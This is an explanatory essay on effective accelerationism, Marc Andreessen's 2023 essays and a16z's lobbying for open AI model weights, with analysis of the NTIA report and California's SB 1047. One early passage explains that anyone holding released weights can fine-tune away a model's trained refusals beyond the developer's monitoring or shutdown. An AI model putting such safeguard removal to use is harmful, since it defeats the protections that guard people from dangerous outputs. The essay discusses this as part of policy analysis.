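# Effective accelerationism and the defense of releasing AI model weights

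## Open weights and the origins of effective accelerationism, 2022 to 2023

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its members want people to build artificial intelligence as fast as possible and spread it widely. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who posts as "Beff Jezos", a play on Jeff Bezos. Members oppose most AI regulation, and many believe anyone should be free to publish and download the weights of AI models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has also argued and lobbied for this freedom.

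### What a person can do with downloaded weights

Weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that a model learns in training. A language model turns text into numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the values it multiplies by. During training, software compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across a huge amount of text. A training run can cost many millions of dollars, and it produces a set of files that anyone who has them can copy.

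A closed model's weights stay private. Users send text to the developer's service, or a partner's, and get text back. The company can keep records, filter requests, suspend an account or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own hardware, where the developer can't monitor use or shut the model off. Researchers can also trace which internal values change as the model processes a question.

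The holder can fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change how it behaves, at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might do this to adapt a model to its own records. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Developers commonly use it to teach a trained model to refuse dangerous requests, so the refusals are stored in the weights, and someone with the files can remove them by training the model on examples of compliance. The files don't include any filters that the developer runs on its own servers.

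Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recall them. The developer may publish a safer version the next day, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's machines or make their owners switch.

Open-source AI in the strict sense requires more than open weights. Others must also have enough information about the data, enough of the code and enough legal rights to study and rebuild the model. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, for instance, under a license that restricted some uses, and it did not release the training data. Verdon and others in this dispute often say "open source" when they mean open weights.

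### From Twitter to Forbes

Beff Jezos tweeted "Introducing effective accelerationism" in May 2022, and The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes the post and the puzzled replies. The same month, four pseudonymous accounts (Jezos, bayeslord, zestular and creatine_cycle) published a newsletter on the idea. The name combines accelerationism, an older philosophy that the British writer Nick Land did most to shape, with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and effective accelerationism (e/acc) defined itself against them from the start. Verdon described how the movement began in a March 2023 conversation published as *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). He had worked in physics, opened anonymous accounts and met bayeslord in Twitter's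 live audio rooms, where a few of them talked about the meaning of life and bonded over mocking EA, AI safety and what he called the "hallmonitor complex".

The movement grew quickly in 2023, when investors including Marc Andreessen added "e/acc" to their profiles. Andreessen also called Beff Jezos a "patron saint" of techno-optimism. Few people knew who ran the Beff Jezos account until Forbes identified Verdon that December, as Fortune (2023) reported. Verdon, a former quantum computing engineer at Google, had since co-founded Extropic, a startup developing a new kind of chip for running AI models. He therefore has a commercial stake in the growth he advocates, although the theory predates the publicity.

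### The argument from physics

Jezos and bayeslord published that theory on July 10, 2022 as *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points that begins with the origin of life. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter with a steady supply of outside energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that absorb and dissipate more of that energy. Jezos and bayeslord conclude from this that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder).

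Proponents of e/acc extend this principle to life, intelligence and society. In their account, living things replicate because more copies consume more energy. Evolution is a special case of the principle, and intelligence is a faster one because it lets a creature find useful patterns within its own lifetime. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism is also a form of intelligence, because it continually moves resources toward the organizations that serve civilization's growth. The goal of e/acc is to follow this "will of the universe" toward larger and smarter civilizations that use ever more energy.

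"Exponentially" refers to a result by the physicist Gavin Crooks, who showed that, under fairly general conditions, a process that produces an amount of entropy σ (in suitable units) is e^σ times as likely as its exact reversal. Processes that dissipate a great deal are therefore very hard to undo. But the theorem compares a process only with its own reverse. It can't rank two different futures by itself, because their likelihood also depends on how easily matter can reach each of them. For example, a forest fire dissipates energy far faster than a forest does, yet forests persist. The philosopher Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, adds that England's theory is highly speculative and that England never extended it to economics.

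Even if the physics were right, it would describe only what tends to happen, and Torres objects that nothing follows from this about what ought to happen. One reader made the same point in a comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, using the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil.

In a 2026 interview on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Verdon said that free energy capture is a much better measure of a civilization's progress than suffering, because it is an objective quantity in physics and suffering is not. This makes energy easier to measure, but it is not a reason to value it. Verdon himself does not keep to the measure. Minutes later, he urged people to avoid "unnecessary suffering" on the way to the future. He also admitted in a 2024 debate that growth and free energy are not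 the only things he values for their own sake, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's detailed notes in *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*. Because he values other things too, physics alone does not settle whether a given acceleration is worth having.

Under the theory, it does not matter whether humans survive in their present form. Its founders profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Hsu asked Verdon about someone for whom nothing could make up for the disappearance of human beings. Verdon replied that selection has biased every creature toward preserving its own genes, and that humans who stay as they are will lose fitness and die out. He expects some people to merge with machines and hopes for a symbiosis. He forecasts this future but gives someone who does not already share his goal no argument for welcoming it.

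### Does selection keep many competitors?

The second step of the argument, which does not depend on the first, concerns control. Jezos and bayeslord hold that regulators work from crude models of a chaotic system and see only part of it, that information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and that a corrupted center corrupts everything below it. They argue that even total surveillance would not help, because any model simple enough for people to understand is too simple to steer a civilization. In their view, planners then suppress variety to make their task easier, which destroys the system's ability to adapt. They conclude that it is best to let the market discover what a new technology is good for.

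This is a strong argument against planning an economy but a weaker one against individual rules, because a rule can work without a complete model of society. Governments protected the ozone layer without one, for example.

Jezos and bayeslord appeal to a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher to argue that variety is valuable. In its simplest form, each type in a population has a share p and a growth rate g, and the average growth rate is ḡ. Selection changes each share at the rate p(g − ḡ), so types that grow faster than average gain share. Multiplying each change by g and summing gives the rate at which the average growth rate rises, which equals the variance of g. If every type grows at the same rate, the variance is zero and the average doesn't rise, which matches the founders' claim that there is no improvement without variety.

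The same equation also creates a problem for them, because selection uses up variety. If two firms start at equal size and one grows at 10 percent a year while the other grows at 12, the faster one will account for about 86 percent of their combined size after a century and about 97 percent after two. Competitors keep coexisting only if something keeps producing new ones, if they occupy separate niches, or if being large is a disadvantage. In July 2026 roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, raised this problem that selection may favor a single winner. Fisher's theorem can't establish the pluralist conclusion, which needs separate evidence about AI markets.

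The founding text doesn't mention model weights. By December 2023, accelerationists had extended their argument from markets to open models. Truthdig reported that they wanted to open-source advanced AI because the best protection against one dangerous system would be a thousand good ones. Torres compared this to the gun lobby's line about good guys with guns, a comparison Verdon's side has embraced. *Guillaume Verdon*, an interview published in the libertarian magazine Reason in December 2024, took up the idea of a "Second Amendment for AI", named after the constitutional right of Americans to bear arms. One traditional defense of that right is that armed citizens can resist a tyrannical government. Applied to AI, the argument is that citizens need capable models of their own because states and large companies will certainly have them.

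Verdon gave the fullest version of this claim on Manifold in 2026, and relied little on thermodynamics. He said the greatest danger is a large gap in AI power, because a company or country far ahead of the rest could model its rivals well enough to dominate them. He therefore argued that capabilities should spread as evenly as possible, and called open source "a great mechanism" for this, though not a perfect one. He blamed the concentration of AI power on people who warn of catastrophe. He argued that they try to reduce the variety of possible futures because they want certainty, and that their warnings help to justify a merger of the state with the AI labs. He accused Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of being obsessed with building a "singleton", one AI that dominates all others, and said there was no market demand for one.

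The argument about concentration of power is the best part of Verdon's case. It doesn't depend on claims about the cosmos, and people who reject e/acc can share the fear behind it. But Verdon assumes that concentration comes mainly from regulators and worried labs, when a company can also pull ahead by selling a better product. Open weights also spread only one source of AI power. People running a downloaded model still need their own chips and depend on whoever can afford to train the next model.

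### Buterin's reply

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, accepts much of this. In *My techno-optimism* (November 2023), he says that technology has enormous benefits and that delaying it by even a decade would do great harm. He also fears that AI will let a political elite of 500 people, "or even a 5-person board", repress a whole country, since surveillance and automation remove the old limits on a ruler's attention. He distrusts plans to save the world that give a small group great and opaque power.

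Buterin doubts that a field of many competing AIs would last. Ethereum has tried for years to keep any one program from running more than half of its network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70 percent to under 45 percent, which Buterin credits to deliberate coordination rather than an automatic market process. Many ordinary markets are natural monopolies. If AI systems improve themselves, the strongest might pull ahead very fast, and after that no force could restore the balance.

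His alternative is "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He argues that people should choose which technologies to accelerate, and favor those that help others protect themselves without relying on a central authority. His examples include air filtering, fast vaccines that anyone can manufacture, secure operating systems and cryptographic proofs of identity. He credits the ozone layer's recovery to agreement between governments rather than to a "techno-capital machine".

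The distinction exposes a weakness in the Second Amendment analogy, because a neighbor's AI model does not stop an engineered virus the way a neighbor's rifle might deter a burglar. Wide access makes people safer only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do, and that will vary by capability. Buterin does not turn this into a rule for releasing weights. He does ask whether to ban the most advanced AI research outright and require open source for whatever remains legal, an arrangement neither camp was proposing.

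Verdon and Buterin debated in March 2026 on a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, partly about whether anyone can steer acceleration. Verdon said on Manifold that nobody can stop progress and that people can only avoid making the journey worse. This is in tension with his warnings about the doomers, because if they could bring about a dark future by regulating, then policy does affect the direction of progress.

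### Should anyone withhold a dangerous design?

Connor Leahy, who campaigns on the risks of AI, debated Verdon for three hours in ML Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, released on February 3, 2024. Leahy had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, a group that published open-weight models. He began by asking whether society should ban any technology at all. According to a viewer's notes on the forum LessWrong, *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, Verdon did not answer directly for some time, then agreed that some technologies might warrant a ban.

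About an hour later Leahy asked whether the blueprints of the F-16 fighter should be open source, and repeatedly demanded an answer. He then asked whether an AI that could design an F-16 should be open source. The second question bears on model weights because publishing a capable model in effect publishes whatever people can get it to design. The viewer thought Leahy was setting traps. A commenter on the same page thought Verdon was evading them, and took Verdon's position to be that open source is good without qualification.

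Toward the end of the debate, Leahy compared unrestrained development to rolling dice forever without removing the fatal faces. Verdon replied that he was not against policy or better institutions, but that it was "far too early" for them. Asked when the right time would come, he said only that it was not now. Mowshowitz's *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy* describes a similar pattern of Verdon moving between modest claims and much stronger ones.

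"Not yet" is a reasonable answer for a closed model, because its developer can restrict it later if the evidence changes, but it is much harder to defend for a model whose weights are already public. If Verdon accepts that some designs are too dangerous to share, he needs a way to recognize a model that could produce them before anyone releases it, and he did not give one in his answer to Leahy.

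## Marc Andreessen's two essays of 2023

Marc Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape in the 1990s and started a16z with Ben Horowitz in 2009. He shares Verdon's dislike of central control but argues mostly from economics and rivalry with China. On June 6, 2023, he published *Why AI Will Save the World*, a nearly 7,000-word essay, on the firm's website. He told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, as Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*. In his introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, Thompson said he generally agreed with Andreessen's view of AI.

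### Benefits, Baptists and Bootleggers

Andreessen argues that human intelligence improves almost every outcome that social scientists measure, from income to health to parenting. He says AI can add to that intelligence, so he expects gains in everything that depends on it. He predicts that every child will have an infinitely patient tutor, and that every scientist, chief executive and general will have an adviser. He also expects faster growth, new medicines and fewer deaths in war, because commanders will make fewer mistakes. He therefore calls spreading AI a "moral obligation".

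In notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, the writer Alan Jacobs replies that people have also used their intelligence to build weapons, and that states at war often intend to kill many people. If AI makes everyone better at what they are trying to do, it also helps people with bad aims. Andreessen concedes this only near the end of the essay.

He next compares the people who want to restrict AI to the Baptists and Bootleggers of American Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they believed drink was ruining society. Bootleggers gained from it because it removed their legal competitors. In AI, the Baptists are people who truly fear a catastrophe, and the Bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation protected a few approved companies from startups and open source. Andreessen thinks the Bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right. His example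 is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He says those banks are now much larger.

This regulatory capture could happen because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose complying with a law costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and half of revenue for one earning $10 million. Developers of open models may have a worse problem, because they can't meet some duties at all. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), a16z's fullest recent statement on the subject, gives the example of a law that requires developers to revoke a user's license, which open-source licenses don't allow.

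This is a good reason to write rules carefully but a weaker reason to have no rules, since legislators can exempt small companies and leave out duties that open developers cannot perform.

### The five fears

Andreessen then takes up five fears about AI and rejects the first four. He calls the first, that AI will kill everyone, a category error because AI is math and code, isn't alive, and so has no goals. But a chess program isn't alive either, and it still finds moves that defeat its opponent's plans. The worry is about systems that act effectively toward an outcome nobody intended, which doesn't require feelings. His argument is stronger when he asks what evidence would prove the fear wrong, which is fair to ask of anyone who wants to restrict a technology. He then drops the question and describes the people who worry about AI risk as a millenarian cult.

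*Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from Point Nine, another venture capital firm, complained that Andreessen was psychoanalyzing his opponents and had said almost nothing about the risk itself. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen that February, also published a reply to the June essay on his podcast's website.

The second fear is that AI will spread hate speech and misinformation. Andreessen accepts that every society bans some content, but says the list of banned content always grows once officials and activists have a way to enforce it. He expects AI to become "the control layer for everything", so whoever decides what it may output will have enormous power. He doesn't mention model weights here, but this is one of the better arguments for releasing them, because someone with their own copy of a model can change the company's rules about speech,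 though they can also remove its rules about weapons.

Andreessen relies on a standard economic argument about jobs. Machines raise output per worker, prices fall, people spend the savings on other things, and that spending creates new work. He says that even if AI replaced all existing labor, prices would fall to almost nothing and entrepreneurs would invent new industries. But if AI can also do the new jobs more cheaply, low prices help only people who still have some income, and he does not explain where that income would come from.

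On inequality, Andreessen argues that owners of a technology get richest by selling it to everyone, as Tesla did when it moved from an expensive sports car to cheaper models. He adds that AI companies must face a free market. His argument therefore depends on competition, which open models can provide.

The fifth fear is that AI will help bad people do bad things, and here Andreessen agrees. He says trying to stop the spread of AI would require a totalitarian world government, because AI is "math and code" and not a rare material like plutonium. Instead, he wants governments to enforce existing laws, since hacking and making bioweapons are already crimes, and to use AI for defense. Relying on existing laws is reasonable for most crimes, but it works less well for an attack that could kill thousands before anyone is arrested, or for an attacker who doesn't expect to survive. Defenses also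 have to be ready before the attack, so delaying the release of a dangerous model has some value.

### No barriers to open source

Andreessen closes with a list of proposals. Large AI companies should build as fast as they can but should not get a government-protected cartel. Startups should be free to compete with them, and the government should neither protect the large companies nor assist the startups. On open source, he writes: "There should be no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever." He also proposes that governments and companies work together on defensive uses, and that the West pursue global dominance in AI.

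Andreessen gives two main reasons for the rule on open source. The first is that open models would compete with both the large companies and the startups. The second is that even if they fail to beat commercial products, students anywhere could use them to learn how AI works, and people without money would still have access to AI. The second reason is easier to defend, because a student can learn a great deal from a model that is two years out of date. But neither reason justifies the word "whatsoever". A student's need for a modest model does not show that anyone should be free to publish the most capable one.

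Andreessen wanted startups to receive no government assistance, but the firm has since changed its position. In 2026 Ramaswamy and Perault asked governments to buy open-source tools, fund their development and give startups affordable access to computing power.

### The manifesto of October 2023

Andreessen's second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, appeared on October 16, 2023. It is more a creed than an argument about AI policy, and most of its paragraphs begin with "We believe". Andreessen says that growth is the source of everything good and that technology is the only lasting source of growth. He describes markets as a "discovery machine" and cites Friedrich Hayek's knowledge problem, the idea that no central planner can gather what people scattered through an economy know. He says technology and markets together form what Nick Land called the techno-capital machine, and that accelerationism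 means deliberately keeping it going.

His strongest claim is that slowing AI leads to deaths. He writes that if AI would have prevented a death, then preventing that AI is "a form of murder". Delay does have victims, and people who call for pauses should count them. But a full count also includes the deaths that delay might prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's delay causes a million deaths but also lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill all eight billion people. If it lowers that chance by more than 1 in 8,000, the delay prevents more deaths than it causes, on average. Andreessen can ignore the deaths that delay might prevent only if he already knows the danger is close to zero, which he tried and failed to establish in June.

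He then lists enemies, which he says are bad ideas and not bad people. They include "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management", along with monopolies, regulatory capture and the precautionary principle. He also denies that techno-optimism is political or utopian. Meyer (2023) disagreed the next day in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The text supports Meyer, since Andreessen takes sides on socialism and universal basic income and imagines 50 billion people living in abundance.

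The manifesto ends with a list of 56 "patron saints" whose work Andreessen recommends in place of citations. They include Adam Smith, Nietzsche and John Galt, a character in a novel. @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord come first and second because the list is alphabetical and the @ sign sorts before letters. Andreessen differs from the e/acc founders, who professed no particular loyalty to biological life. He calls the techno-capital machine "pro-human" and insists that it works for people.

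Andreessen does not mention open source or open weights in the manifesto, but he supplies premises that a16z later used to defend them. One is that useful knowledge is scattered, which suggests that many people should be able to adapt a model without asking its maker. Another is that monopolies are the enemy, which free models could help to fight. Ramaswamy and Perault make both points. Yet Andreessen also writes that "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels", and if that were reliably true, open models would hardly be needed to prevent them. Horowitz seems less sure that markets are enough, since the topics of a later a16z interview, *Ben Horowitz*, include what happens if a handful of leading labs come to dominate AI.

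### Who gains from the argument?

The Bootlegger story may explain why some executives ask for regulation, but it cannot show that the danger they describe is unreal. Andreessen partly admits this when he says the Baptists may be right. He also stretches the story by counting researchers as probable Bootleggers if a university or think tank pays them to raise concerns. One of the links he gives to support this leads to a Stanford project that, as Jacobs points out, found many benefits in AI as well as causes for concern.

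If a financial interest is grounds for suspicion, Andreessen is open to suspicion too. On the day the June essay appeared, Guzman (2023) noted in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* that AI was central to many startups Andreessen invests in. Disconnect, a critical technology newsletter, presented the essay as his firm's new story after its earlier enthusiasm, cryptocurrency, had collapsed. Andreessen has also been a director of Meta since June 2008, according to the company's *Leadership and Governance* page. He was on its board when it released Llama 2, six weeks after he called for open source to spread without barriers.

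a16z's investments do not all point the same way. The firm's newsletter, in a16z's *The Power Brokers*, lists OpenAI and xAI among its holdings, and both keep their leading models closed. The investment database at Tech.eu lists Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which have released open weights. Both lists are later than the essays, so they can't establish what the firm owned in 2023. A stake in both camps makes it hard to explain a16z's support for open models as a bet on one set of developers. Its interest in light regulation is much plainer, as is its interest in cheap models that its many other startups can build on. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, surveyed 18 of its most controversial investments for a campaign group and argued that lax rules would help the firm's profits. None of this refutes Andreessen, for the same reason that his remarks about Bootleggers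 do not refute the people he criticizes.

### Who can pay for the next model?

The competition argument has a more serious problem. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in August 2023 that AI differs from ordinary software because it relies on specialized, costly resources held by a few large technology companies. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, they add that people are now projecting the old promises of open-source software onto "open" AI. Programmers can write software together in their spare time, but a leading model also needs huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, as the computer scientist Yoav Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*.

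Releasing a model's weights can make it harder to recover the cost of training it. Suppose a model costs $500 million to train and $1 to run for each million words. A closed developer charging $3 per million words makes $2 on each million and recovers the training cost after selling 250 million of these. If the weights are public, other companies can run the same model and charge just over $1. Users get a much better price, but the developer must find the $500 million elsewhere, as Meta could from its advertising profits. Competition in running models may therefore depend on a few very large companies choosing to release their weights, whether out of generosity or strategy.

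a16z's best reply is that people don't need to train a leading model to benefit from one. They can adapt an existing model, and often a small one is good enough. Ramaswamy and Perault cite research estimating that a switch from closed models to open ones would have cut average prices by more than 70 percent in 2025 and saved consumers $25 billion. That is a large gain, and it weakens the hold of any single supplier. It doesn't create more organizations able to train the next model. Public money might, which is why the firm's later call for shared computing power matters.

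Some critics of corporate "openness" reach a similar conclusion. The AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded, says meaningful openness challenges concentrated power. Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024) argues that openness alone is not enough and calls for public digital infrastructure.

Andreessen's claim that only a totalitarian state could control AI depends partly on the cost of training. If training a leading model requires a vast data center, a government can regulate the few companies that own one without monitoring every laptop. If training becomes cheap, control gets much harder, but the objection about concentration also weakens. He cannot easily argue both that AI is available to everyone and that a few companies might corner it, unless he distinguishes ordinary models from leading ones.

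### Open weights and rivalry with China

In the June essay, Andreessen calls Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk and borrows Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy: "We win, they lose." He does not address in that essay how this strategy conflicts with publishing weights, which Chinese companies and the Chinese military can download as easily as anyone else.

One answer is that China can get the weights anyway. In a16z's *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, Andreessen said that it is very easy to steal a software company's code by paying a cleaner to plug in a USB stick at night. He was explaining why open source helps national security. Keeping code secret doesn't remove its flaws, he argued, and publishing it attracts people who find and fix them. This is less true of weights, because nobody can find a flaw by reading billions of numbers,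 although researchers who have the files can run more tests on them.

The strength of the theft argument depends on how likely theft is. If China has a 90 percent chance of stealing a model, publishing it raises China's chance of getting it by only 10 percentage points, compared with 80 points if the chance of theft is 20 percent. Better security could make theft less likely, and Andreessen's story about the cleaner is at least as good an argument for better security as for publication. Theft also usually gives a model to one government, whereas publication gives it to criminals and small groups who could never have stolen it.

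The firm's other answer is that the world should build on American models. Ramaswamy and Perault argue that whoever supplies the models that other people build products on will influence the technology and the values within it. They wrote after Chinese open models had become the more popular choice, which made the case more urgent. Their argument gives an American government a reason to accept that rivals will benefit from a release, provided that many more users elsewhere come to rely on American technology.

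How much influence this would bring is uncertain. The United States could cut off a foreign user of a closed service, but it cannot withdraw weights that someone has already downloaded. Anyone who dislikes the values in an American model can also remove them by fine-tuning. The lasting influence may be the habit of building with American tools, which helps American companies more clearly than it spreads American values.

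## Lobbying against limits on open models, late 2023 to July 2025

After Andreessen called for no regulatory barriers to open source, a16z took that position to Congress, the British parliament, the White House and the California legislature. Verdon appears to have had no part in this lobbying. Andreessen, Horowitz, their partner Martin Casado and the firm's chief legal officer signed the lobbying's main documents. They based their arguments on competition, security and law, not thermodynamics.

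### The claim that AI was no longer a black box

Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held a series of forums on AI in 2023. Andreessen spoke at the October forum on innovation and is on the witness list in the Office of Senator Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, for a later forum on December 6, Casado (2023) warned that prohibiting or inhibiting open-source AI would weaken security, leave AI to a few large companies and shut out academics who can't afford to train their own models.

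Like Andreessen, Casado argued that open code is safer because more people check it for flaws. Supporters of AI safety rules often pointed out that even a model's developers can't fully explain how it reaches its outputs, but Casado replied that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem". a16z made the same claim to a House of Lords inquiry. The claim also appeared in a November 2023 letter to President Biden signed by Andreessen, Horowitz, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, the programmer John Carmack and others.

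The claim was false. In October 2023 researchers at Anthropic had broken down part of a tiny, single-layer language model into a few thousand recognizable patterns, which they considered a notable advance. Nobody could do the same for a whole commercial model. Schumer himself had called AI "a black box" in a speech that June, which Capps, another forum witness, quoted at the start of his statement. Carmack later said he had not proofread the letter to Biden, and both he and Casado admitted the claim was wrong.

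In 2024 Anthropic's team found millions of such patterns in one of its commercial models, and in 2025 it traced how some of them combine to produce an answer. But the 2025 method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. Researchers still can't rule out a dangerous ability by reading a large model's weights.

A solution would have removed one of the main reasons for caution about releasing weights. Casado could have made a better argument by saying, truthfully, that the problem is unsolved and that outside researchers need weights to work on it.

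### Biden's order and the test of marginal risk

Biden had signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. The letter's signers raised concerns about possible restrictions on open-source AI, according to McNamara's summary in *Open Source AI* (2023). The order did not restrict open weights, but it required the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on their risks and benefits.

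a16z's founders described the order quite differently. Horowitz told Axios (2024) that parts of it, including its approach to open source, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". A week earlier, in an interview for Conversations with Tyler (2024), Andreessen had called its direct commands "quite benign". His complaint was that it invited some 15 agencies to claim authority over AI. On open weights Andreessen was closer to the mark, since a request for a report protects no company from competition.

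The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, ran the inquiry and received 332 comments. On March 27, 2024, a16z filed a comment, which it later cited for the claim that open models lower barriers to entry, increase competition and reduce bias. The same day, Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, urged the agency to consider marginal risk, the harm that releasing a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with other tools.

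Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had worked out this test a month before in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, estimates the existing risk without open models, and examines the existing defenses. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk the release would add, assesses how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

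Suppose that each year 1,000 criminals attempt a certain fraud and 10 succeed using search engines and closed models. If 12 would succeed with a new open model, its marginal risk is two more successful frauds a year. Critics who count all 12 blame the model for 10 that would happen anyway. But analysts who compare each model only with the one before can miss a trend. If five releases each add two successes, no single release looks important, yet the number of successful frauds a year doubles to 20.

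Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, bioweapons and scams, and found that most earlier studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. They also described benefits that overlap with a16z's case, such as letting hospitals and banks use a model without sending private data to its developer. They added limits that the firm tends to leave out: developers of open models usually can't learn from users' conversations as closed developers can, and some research needs the training data as well as the weights.

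Nobody had measured the risk of open models well, so the lack of evidence did not show that they were safe. The same paper stressed that a release is irreversible. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for a model with new abilities than for one that only matches what people can already download.

NTIA published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) on July 30. The agency adopted the marginal-risk test and concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised against restricting open weights "at this time" but kept the option to restrict some of them later. The agency also admitted that measuring marginal risks and benefits is "extremely difficult", as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights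 in report to White House* (2024).

NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence, set thresholds and be ready to act. One of its most useful proposals was to measure how long open models take to match the abilities of the best closed ones. If the lag is a year, officials have a year to study a dangerous ability in a closed model before it appears in one that anyone can download. NTIA warned that otherwise the government might get the evidence for a restriction only after developers had built or released the model.

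a16z got the immediate result it wanted, but NTIA rejected its founder's "whatsoever". Nothing in the agency's summary or recommendations credits the firm with the outcome. Its comment was one of 332, and academics had supplied the test that NTIA used.

### What SB 1047 required

California was considering binding rules in the same months. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May (Fortune, 2024). In an open letter, a16z said the bill would "stifle open-source AI".

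The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned such a model became the developer of a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency could change the numbers of operations starting in 2027 but could adjust the dollar amounts only for inflation.

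A developer had to write a safety plan before training, follow it and publish a redacted copy. It had to test the model before release and hire an outside auditor each year. It also had to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, to keep the model and its derivatives from causing "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from weapons such as engineered viruses, at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or something similarly serious. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is a rough version of the marginal-risk test.

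Developers also had to be able to shut down a model's training and any copies they controlled, but not copies on other people's machines.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that took $200 million of computing to train, the maximum would be $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one. The attorney general could also seek damages.

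### A startup fine-tunes Llama for $1 million

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 after training it with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That was 38 percent of the bill's threshold, so the bill would not have covered the model, regardless of its cost. Nor would it have covered a startup that spent $1 million fine-tuning the model, because the fine-tuning rule applied only to versions of covered models.

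Suppose Meta trains a successor with 4.1 times as much computing, the yearly growth rate a16z cited. That model would take about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and Meta would have to comply if the computing cost more than $100 million. The startup still would not have to comply, because it has spent $1 million, a tenth of the $10 million minimum. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, $1 million buys 10^24, a thirtieth of the fine-tuning threshold.

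a16z confused these two thresholds. In a letter to Wiener on August 2, 2024, signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said that at least three existing models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, and named Llama 3.1 405B as one of them. But that was the computing Meta used to train Llama in the first place. The lower threshold applied to the computing someone uses to fine-tune a model that is already covered.

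### Startups, prison and the "kill switch"

Ramaswamy was answering a July 1 letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, in which Wiener (2024) accused two investment firms, a16z and Y Combinator (which funds and trains young startups), of spreading false claims about the bill. Wiener said that the bill's $100 million minimum excluded all startups. Ramaswamy replied that many AI startups, including several that a16z had funded, had raised well over $100 million.

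Each of them overstated the case. A company can raise $100 million without spending that much on computing for a single model, and very few startups train models that expensive, but the bill did not exempt those that did. a16z had a better complaint about fine-tuning. A California State Assembly analysis from June shows that the fine-tuning threshold then had no minimum cost, so it would have covered more small companies as computing became cheaper. Legislators added a $10 million minimum in August.

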